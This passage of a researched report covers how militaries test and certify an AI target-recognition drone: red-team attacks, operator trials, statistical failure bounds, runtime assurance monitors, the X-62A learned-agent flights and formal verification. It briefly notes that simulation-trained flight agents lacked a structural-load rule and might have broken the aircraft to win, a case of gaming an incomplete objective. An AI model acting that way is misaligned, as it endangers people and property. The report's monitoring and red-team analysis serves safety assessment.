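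Militaries can give the testers who play the enemy, known as a red team, the information a real enemy would probably have. A team with a captured drone could try thousands of paint patterns against its network, while a team that had only watched the drone fly would have to guess. Armies often lose drones, so a test with only the less informed team would make the drone look harder to fool than it is.

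### Trials with operators

The last stage adds the people who will use the drone. Operators who trust the network too much approve its mistakes, and those who trust it too little reject good targets. Take again a network that makes 990 correct nominations and 10 wrong ones:

| Operator | Wrong targets struck | Correct targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 990 |
| Rejects nine wrong nominations and no correct ones | 1 | 990 |
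| Rejects all the wrong nominations and 40 percent of the correct ones | 0 | 594 |

Testers need to count both wrong strikes and destroyed tanks. The most distrustful operator would score best if they counted only wrong strikes, and counting only destroyed tanks would not let them distinguish a careful operator from one who approves everything.

A realistic trial may not test the operator's judgment. If 1 in 100 of the network's nominations is wrong, an operator who sees 50 has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no wrong ones. Testers can insert wrong nominations, but if they insert ten, the operator will soon learn to distrust the network and may become more watchful than in combat. Long trials with few inserted errors are closer to real use, but they need more flying time and crews.

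Under the manual, testers evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behavior. Testers could fly the drone into haze without warning and time how long the operator takes to stop relying on the boxes.

According to the AI guidebook, testers need to check whether decisions had valid reasons as well as good outcomes, because tests cover too few situations for outcomes alone to be enough. An operator who rejects an ambulance as a target only because the video froze has made the right choice by luck. Asking operators to explain their choices and recording where they look would help identify such cases. But there is no settled way to score how well people and machines work together, and the guidebook on autonomous systems describes the department's measures as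 neither comprehensive nor mature.

### How much the government tester may see

The AI guidebook uses "visibility" to mean access to information about how a model makes decisions. Visibility should let people outside the development team judge when the model is trustworthy. A model can pass a few tests by luck, so testers need evidence that it gives right answers for the right reasons.

How thoroughly testers can investigate a system depends on which parts they can access. In some systems, the government cannot send inputs to the model separately from the rest of the equipment. The guidebook's methods suggest four degrees of access, each including the ones above it. The last column shows how a tester could check whether the drone's network treats mud as a sign of armor.

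| Access | Tests it permits | Checking for reliance on mud |
|---|---|---|
| The complete drone only | Flight trials, simulation of the whole drone, red-team attacks | Park a tank on clean concrete and a truck in mud |
| The network's inputs and outputs | Scores on withheld images, metamorphic tests, automated searches on the network itself | Edit the mud out of a picture and see whether the probability of "armored vehicle" falls |
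| Training images and records | Searches for near-copies, wrong labels and missing vehicle types | Count how many tanks and how many trucks stand on mud |
| The parameters | Direct calculation of which pixels most affect an answer; for some networks, mathematical limits on the worst error | See whether the most influential pixels lie on the mud |

A tester who has only the drone can still discover the problem, but has to think of mud as a possible cause and find a tank to park for the test. Greater access makes such checks easier and can reveal problems nobody suspected. A count of the training images might show that every tank also faces left. That wouldn't prove the network uses this clue, so the tester would want to mirror some images and see whether its answers changed.

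The manual requires program managers to ensure that operational testers have the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organizations are also supposed to help shape contracts so that they provide the trained parameters and training settings in enough detail to evaluate the developer's reported results. The program has to negotiate this access before it signs the contract. Britain's purchase of the Chinook Mk 3 showed the risk of not securing such access.

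Access is already a problem. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force said in a survey for a GAO audit that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

The manual goes further than Directive 3000.09 in one respect. It lists interpretability, or how well humans can interpret a model's decisions, among the subjects testers evaluate when judging whether a system is effective and suitable for service. But it sets no measure of interpretability and no minimum level, so testers could report that the drone's network was almost impossible to interpret and still find the drone effective.

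### Whether the testers can do the work

All of this takes people who understand both neural networks and weapons, and the manual requires test teams to include AI experts. The 2025 staff cuts at DOT&E weakened outside oversight but did not directly remove the people who would fly the drone on a range, because those people work for the military departments.

DOT&E must approve any exception to the manual for programs on its shortened oversight list, but the manual does not name anyone to approve exceptions for other programs. If the drone program left the list, it might skip the independent image set without anyone outside its own service objecting.

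The Pentagon's AI office is also understaffed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026, examined the department's Responsible AI program, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the division in charge of the program was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring.

A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort for the program. The AI office's records listed 29 of them as unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of 10 authorized Responsible AI positions as of February. These figures cover the office, which sets policy and supports testers, but not the test ranges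 themselves. An unfinished line of effort may be nearly complete or barely started.

GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council that coordinates Responsible AI and address the division's staffing needs. The council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. EconoTimes reports that the department agreed with both recommendations and that GAO lists both as open. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the division was being restructured.

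GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four had not identified their project's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps answered that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Many targeting systems are classified, so their testers could also lack these tools.

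The department may not know how many suitable people it has. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partially agreed and planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

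## How many tests it takes to rule out rare failures

A bad network can pass a test by luck. If 1 in 50 of the drone's nominations is wrong, twice the limit of 1 in 100, the network still has about a 13 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right. Testers can calculate how many successes in a row they need before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For a limit of 1 in 100, they need a few hundred, which a drone program can manage. The much lower failure rates that safety engineers want when lives are at stake soon require more tests than any program could fly.

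### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the failure rate that testers want to rule out. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly want a system that bad to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

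*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. When *p* is small, the result is close to 3 ÷ *p*, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Corresponding claim about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | The network misses at most 5 percent of armored vehicles |
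| 1 in 100 | 299 | The network keeps to its wrong-target limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | The drone and a careful operator rarely strike the wrong kind of vehicle |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | The network keeps to its limit on nominating ambulances |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | The network keeps to an ambulance limit ten times stricter |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | The risk of a fatal accident is only Medium under MIL-STD-882E |

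Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence, meaning that a network whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

The test can also fail good networks. One with a true rate of 1 in 200, twice as good as required, would complete 299 nominations without an error only 22 percent of the time. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need more trials. The chance of seeing at most one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which for *p* = 0.01 does not fall to 5 percent until *n* reaches 473. They also have to choose the rule before they start. If they plan 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a network with a rate of 1 in 100 has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance to about 7.6 percent.

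### How many live trials a real weapon gets

StormBreaker, also called the Small Diameter Bomb II, is a glide bomb whose seeker can distinguish wheeled vehicles from tracked ones. It succeeded in 19 of 22 developmental flights in its main attack mode, where success included classifying the target, according to DOT&E's *SDB II* report for fiscal year 2017. Aircraft released 59 bombs in the operational tests that followed. DOT&E's *SDB II* report for 2019 lists 45 successes, nine failures and five releases that did not count as tests. The algorithm or the seeker caused three of the failures.

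The test plan for the Small Diameter Bomb II required only 56 releases. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* (2020) judged the flight tests adequate to evaluate the bomb's effectiveness, and the Air Force approved it for use that September. Including developmental flights, the total was 138, according to The Aviationist's *StormBreaker SDB II Achieves 100% Success Rate During F-35C Testing* (2024). Even 138 successes in a row would only have ruled out a failure rate above about 2 percent. Testing is limited by more than money. In fiscal 2024 the program completed two successful operational tests on one type of aircraft and none on another, and DOT&E's *SDB II* report for that year lists the availability of test ranges among the reasons.

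Testers gathered far more data by carrying the seeker past targets without dropping the bomb, completing more than 2,260 target runs. If the runs had been independent and every classification correct, the data would have ruled out an error rate above about 1 in 750. The drone's testers could do the same, since the network makes nominations whether or not the drone is armed. This would let them collect 299 nominations, but not 30,000 separate encounters with ambulances.

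### The 1993 limits on testing

Two papers from 1993 showed that such testing falls far short of demonstrating the reliability that the most critical software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, which might be required to fail less than once in a billion 10-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

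The two NASA engineers also examined ways around the problem. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1 percent after the sixth. To reach the goal, its programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

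Alternatively, separate teams can write three versions of a program, and the system can use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as testing the whole system directly.

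The same objection applies to the earlier figure of about one wrong strike in 1,000 for the drone with a careful operator, which comes from multiplying the network's error rate by the operator's. Haze that makes a truck look like a tank to the network may also fool the operator. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that when a system fails only if every part fails, and the failures may be related in any way, testing the parts has no advantage over testing the whole. The drone's testers therefore need to measure how often operators catch the network's own mistakes, not just mistakes the testers inserted.

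Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit for an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system. After *t* hours without a failure, that observer should expect a 50:50 chance of another *t* hours without one. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours can't conclude that the system has even odds of running a million hours without a failure unless they essentially believed it before testing.

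Neither argument depends on how the software was made. Software does not wear out, and for a given input and internal state it is either right or wrong. Its failures look random because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and only some of them trigger a fault. This is true of both Patriot's hand-written code and a network with frozen parameters. Littlewood and Strigini extend the argument to any design complex enough to contain undetected mistakes, including pure hardware.

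With conventional code, however, engineers can sometimes prove part of the program correct and test only the rest. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). If a proof covered all but a thousandth of the inputs the program will receive, three million runs within that thousandth would be enough. Nobody can write such a proof for recognizing ambulances, because the task has no complete specification.

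Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, since protection from the enemy competes with protection from faults. The drone's 1-in-100 limit is an example. Under the 1993 limits, testers can still check that requirement, but they cannot demonstrate a one-in-a-million accident rate by test flights.

### Assumptions that war breaks

All these numbers apply only if the trials resemble real use. StormBreaker's testers measured its destructive effect on stand-ins for older tanks, and DOT&E recommended that they assess its effect on modern ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each condition will occur and drawing test cases in those proportions. A force could do this for the drone's weather and terrain, but it cannot know the mix of vehicles in a future war. *Controlling the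 Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for stopping tests once the chance of a new kind of failure is low enough, but this rule also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the tests.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 299 nominations come from repeated passes over ten vehicles, and the network gets every view of a given vehicle right or every view wrong. The testers then have only ten trials, which rule out only an error rate above 26 percent. Real tests fall between this case and full independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

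The system must also stay the same during the count. StormBreaker's engineers put fixes for most of its failures into the next software release, so the 59 drops were evidence about an older version. After a fix, a contractor may want to restart the count and disregard the failure. Salako and Muhammad describe an earlier calculation in which a program had to handle 4,602 demands without failing. After one failure, the more cautious option was to count that failure, assume the fix had changed nothing, and require 9,229 demands in total. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a retrained network, because retraining can make it worse.

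Random trials measure how often failures occur by chance, but an enemy will try to cause them. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes the network ignore a tank. Random tests will almost never include that pattern, but an army that discovers it can paint it on every tank.

Testers can also search for such failures, but a search that finds none is not always reassuring. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a red team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, one unsuccessful attack is as informative as about 4,400 failure-free random trials used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. If the team breaks 90 percent of both, an unsuccessful attack provides no evidence either way. The drone's testers would therefore need to know how often the same team breaks other networks, both safe and unsafe.

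### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before the drone flies, its testers score the network on withheld images and examine its training data. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with trial results, but an assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify such detailed probabilities, and when trials produce few failures, the invented details can determine the result.

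Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that supports the claim least. After *n* trials without a failure, that belief puts all of θ on ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, the highest rate the assessor can accept, because a barely unacceptable system is the kind of bad system most likely to have a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives

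confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose earlier evidence makes an assessor 90 percent confident that the drone's wrong-target rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the assessor wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 100. After 83 correct nominations, the term for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.9 × 0.999⁸³ ≈ 0.828, and the term for a rate of 1 in 100 is 0.1 × 0.99⁸³ ≈ 0.043. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.043), or about 95 percent.

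| Confidence before the trials that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Correct nominations needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 83 |
| 80 percent | 173 |
| 50 percent | 326 |
| 10 percent | 569 |

Strong earlier evidence thus reduces the 299 trials by more than two-thirds, while an assessor who starts out doubtful needs more than 299. No number of successful trials would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor gave such rates zero probability before testing.

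A single wrong nomination is more damaging here than under the ordinary bound. After an error, the least favorable belief is that a network meeting the goal never makes mistakes, which would mean that this network does not meet it. Confidence falls to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the assessor's evidence was too weak to exclude that belief. If the assessor could also show that the error rate was no lower than 1 in 10,000, confidence would return to 95 percent after 539 nominations, including the error.

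*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which count errors without distinguishing false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even with conservative methods. For each error, the drone's log should therefore record whether the network nominated a truck or missed a tank.

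Zhao and colleagues extend the method to systems that change. In their example, one version of a self-driving car needs 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that an update is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original did, because the assessor has no separate evidence that the new version meets the goal.

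All of this depends on where the initial confidence comes from. Test scores, experience with similar networks and perhaps interpretability evidence could support it. But if the withheld images show mud under every tank, a high score on them does not justify 90 percent confidence. Assuming that a system is safe, as people did with the Nimrod, would also lead them to choose a high number.

### When simulated trials count

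A simulated success counts toward the bound only if the drone would also have succeeded in reality. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the drone passes in the simulator but fails in the field. More simulation reduces uncertainty only about the simulated failure rate. To limit the rate of false passes, testers have to repeat simulated cases live. The zero-failure bound applies to these comparisons too, so 299 matching pairs rule out disagreement in more than 1 case in 100. A million more simulated successes would not lower that 1-in-100 limit unless testers had some other reason to trust the simulator.

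Physics supplies such a reason for a weapon's flight path. DOT&E found StormBreaker's simulation adequate for the motion that flight tests had covered. But the simulation had no data on modern small boats, so it could not show how the seeker would respond to them. No comparable theory predicts how a network will respond to an artificial picture of a tank. Simulated pictures can still expose failures, and Zhao and colleagues allow an assessor to start with more confidence if the simulation produces none.

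Testers have more reason to count replays of real video from the drone's camera, at least as tests of the network alone, as long as the scenes are new and separate. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. They also noted that someone has to check whether each answer is right. A computer could run the network on 30,000 pictures of ambulances in an afternoon, but the testers would first have to find 30,000 different scenes with an ambulance in them.

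## Limiting what an opaque component can do

If a military cannot test a network enough to trust it, it can design the weapon so that some of the network's mistakes do no harm. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex component when the component approaches a defined limit. This method suits flying, where engineers can state the limits as numbers. It is much harder to apply to target recognition.

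### How runtime assurance works

Some F-16s have carried such a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014 to protect their human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same design can protect an aircraft flown by a neural network, because the monitor does not depend on how the pilot makes decisions.

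Suppose the example drone had a second neural network that steered it. The drone's computer might repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. The steering network proposes a command, such as "keep descending".
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be a tenth of a second later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the drone within its limits from there.
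4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over and flies a fixed maneuver, such as a pull-up.
5. The steering network gets control back once the drone meets a release condition, such as level flight at a safe height.

The third step is needed because a drone can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent a violation.

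The drone's operating envelope has a minimum height of 500 meters. Let *h* be the predicted height and *v* the predicted speed of descent after the next tenth of a second. Let *t* be the delay before the pull-up takes effect and *a* the upward acceleration it then provides. The drone loses *vt* meters during the delay and another *v*² ÷ 2*a* while the pull-up stops the descent. The monitor therefore lets a command through only if

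*h* − 500 ≥ *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

With a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the limits are:

| Speed of descent (m/s) | Height lost in the delay (m) | Height lost in the pull-up (m) | Lowest predicted height allowed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 515 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 550 |
| 40 | 20 | 160 | 680 |

If the drone is at 551 meters and descending at 20 meters per second, the next step would take it to 549 meters, so the monitor rejects the command. The backup takes over at 551 meters, and the drone levels off at 501 meters.

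This calculation does not depend on the steering network, so developers could retrain the network every week without invalidating the verification of the monitor and the backup. Runtime assurance therefore removes much of the difficulty of changing a system after approval, but only for limits that the monitor enforces. Hobbs and colleagues caution that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary.

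The guarantee depends on accurate numbers. If a heavier load cut the pull-up to 4 meters per second squared, a drone that started its recovery at 550 meters would sink to 490 meters. An altimeter that read 30 meters too high would cause a similar violation. Engineers can add a safety margin, but a large one makes the backup interrupt safe flights.

Such interruptions can lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To find out when a pull-up would feel justified, engineers had pilots fly toward the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. The engineers then accepted automatic recoveries that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

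Limits can also conflict. A drone that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area may have to climb across the boundary to avoid crashing. If a separate monitor enforces each limit, someone has to decide which monitor takes priority. A single system that considers both limits may find a turn that satisfies them, but it is harder to verify than separate monitors.

The backup can itself be a neural network if the monitor checks every plan it produces. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup must provide a plan for reaching safety before the main controller's next command can go through. If the new plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. The researchers proved that the design prevents collisions and applied it to groups of F-16s controlled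 by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### Fighters flown by learned agents

The best-known military tests of learned flight controllers took place on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI programs that fly the aircraft. In 2023 these programs flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, machine learning had been "historically prohibited due to high risk and lack of independent control".

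The agents learned through billions of simulated engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Developers added one before the live flights. Such a gap is harmless in a simulator if someone notices it, but in flight an agent might have broken the aircraft while trying to win.

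Flight safety depended mainly on testing the agents gradually and keeping pilots aboard. Agents had to fly safely in simulation before they flew the X-62A. They started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to attacks, and eventually came within 2,000 feet of the other jet. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the agent at any time. The pilots never had to do so, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), which counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the aircraft also had fail-safes and never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight.

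This record shows that a force can test learned agents in a dangerous task without losing an aircraft, but it is weak evidence that the agents could fly without the pilots. The pilots switched between agents, and engineers changed the software between flights and sometimes after takeoff. Even if the 21 flights had been independent trials of a single agent, they would rule out only a pilot takeover rate above about 13 percent per flight. The officials also declined to say who won the dogfights.

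*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the X-62A work had left out, including real sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The Air Force addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026, when agents used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

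*U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes a parallel program that month that tested safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by the operator. The program also put an outside company's agent on the aircraft. It matters more than the other program for uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilots aboard to disconnect an agent and will need automatic limits instead. How often the rules intervened, and whether they did so in time, would be a better measure of safety than the number of intercepts.

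DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a second type of test aircraft, a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot remains in the cockpit for the current tests and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. A fleet of these aircraft will test several agents together to prepare for pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft.

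### Proving that a network obeys a rule

Runtime assurance catches unsafe commands in flight, while formal verification aims to show beforehand that a network will never give them, by proving that it has a stated property for every input in a given range. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) explains that its designers trained neural networks to imitate a large table of the right advice for each situation, using less memory and time than the table.

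The prototype had 45 networks. Each took in five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It ranked five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could prove properties of these networks. One property is that when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" for any distance, angle or speed within set bounds.

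Each network had 300 neurons, arranged in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 parameters. Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If someone fixes which case applies to every neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

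A tiny network shows how tools avoid checking every case. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1. The first neuron outputs *x*, the second outputs *x* − 0.5 or zero, whichever is larger, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The task is to prove the network's output is never negative. A quick method is to track the range of each neuron separately. The first can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 0.5, so this method can only guarantee an output of at least −0.5, and the proof fails.

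Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second neuron outputs zero and the result is *x*. If *x* is greater than 0.5, the result is *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The result is not negative in either case. Reluplex starts with all the equations together and lets some neurons temporarily break their rule. It splits into cases only where it cannot otherwise repair them. It ends with a proof or a specific input that violates the property, though it may take too long to finish.

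*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a faster successor called Marabou, as well as quicker methods based on ranges, which can fail to prove properties that are true. Later tools can handle much larger networks if the question is narrow enough. According to *Vehicle* (2022), most work in the field concerns robustness, which means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. For the drone, a tool might prove that changing the brightness of any pixels in a particular picture of a truck by up to 1 percent would not make the network label it "armored vehicle". The proof would cover only that picture and those brightness changes, so it would not apply to a picture of the same truck with a tarpaulin.

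Full proofs for realistic systems are still some way off. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026), which extends the method to a type of network often used for images, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that such proofs could work on real systems. Computer-vision models can have thousands of times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as out of reach and recommends runtime assurance as a practical complement.

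Even with faster tools, engineers would still struggle to state the property they want to verify. Each ACAS Xu input has a physical meaning, so they can write "close, straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives the drone's network three million inputs, and no set of ranges for those inputs picks out the pictures of buses. Engineers also have no table of correct answers for pictures.

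### Proofs for the surrounding code

Proofs about conventional code have advanced faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs will not crash or misuse memory when run from 239 entry points on inputs under 64 megabytes, assuming a particular model of the processor and operating system.

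A weapons program could use such methods on the drone's monitor, its backup controller and the code that blocks firing without approval. This would make runtime assurance easier to verify and more trustworthy. But a program can run without crashing and still be wrong, as Patriot's clock was, so the drone's developers would also have to prove that the monitor computes the right minimum height. A proof about the program that runs the recognition network would show that it multiplies and adds correctly, but the network's parameters could still make it rely on mud.

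### What airworthiness rules ask for

U.S. military aircraft programs draw their airworthiness criteria from MIL-HDBK-516, a Pentagon handbook. The 2014 edition, MIL-HDBK-516C, covers software but has no criteria specific to neural networks. A program that plans to fly a neural network has to agree with its airworthiness authority on how the network could satisfy criteria written for conventional code. Like the level-of-rigor tasks in MIL-STD-882E, those criteria are easier to meet for the software around a network than for the network itself.

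Civil aviation has begun to write rules for learned components, which do not bind the military but could give it a method to borrow. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards organizations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on a development and certification standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee first studied why existing aviation standards could not be used reliably for AI, and SAE International published the results as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

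The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a later date, December 31, 2026. The committee does not appear to have published the standard by the start of December 2026, so a program cannot yet use it as a settled basis for certification.

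The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing regulations. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and covers AI that learns from data. It applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2) (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

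The proposed third issue of a separate EASA guidance paper adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent. It was still a proposal in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). The drone's recognition network, which only suggests targets to an operator, would resemble a Level 1 or Level 2 system if it were civil. An air-combat agent on an uncrewed aircraft would be closer to Level 3, which has the least developed rules.

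Runtime assurance is a way to certify some aircraft before these rules are complete. The standards organization ASTM has published a standard for its use in uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe one approach in which the developer thoroughly verifies the monitor, the backup and the switch, which protect the aircraft from a main controller that cannot meet current standards. An authority could then approve a network that steers the drone, provided the other parts could always prevent a crash, but this would not help with the network that recognizes vehicles.

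### Why target recognition has no simple monitor

A rule that a drone must stay above 500 meters is easy to monitor, because an altimeter measures height without using the network and a short formula establishes whether the drone can still recover. There is no such instrument or formula for checking whether the network is right that an object is a tank and not a bus. A program that could reliably check this would have to recognize tanks itself. Engineers cannot write such a program by hand, and if they trained one, they would have a second opaque component to verify.

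As a safe backup for recognition, the drone can decline to nominate the vehicle. This avoids harming anyone in an ambulance, although missing a tank may endanger friendly troops. But there is no reliable way to decide when to use that backup.

This is unfortunate because recognition is one of the main reasons to use machine learning. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

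### Partial answers

**Geographic limits** are easy to enforce. The drone's computer checks its own position and the vehicle's against a map, and stops nominating if either is outside a permitted area. A boundary that excluded highways would avoid the sharp rise in wrong targets that heavy civilian traffic causes, as long as the traffic stayed on the road. It would also help enforce the force's limit on other vehicles. But the boundary does not protect a bus that crosses the permitted area, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation. The drone should therefore stop nominating whenever its position is uncertain.

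A second sensor can sometimes check part of the network's answer. A laser scanner could measure a vehicle's length, and a few lines of code could reject anything longer than 11 meters. This would stop a strike on a 12-meter bus that the network had labeled a tank, but not a strike on a minibus or on an ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier. Such checks are worth adding because engineers can verify them completely without understanding the network, but they catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated.

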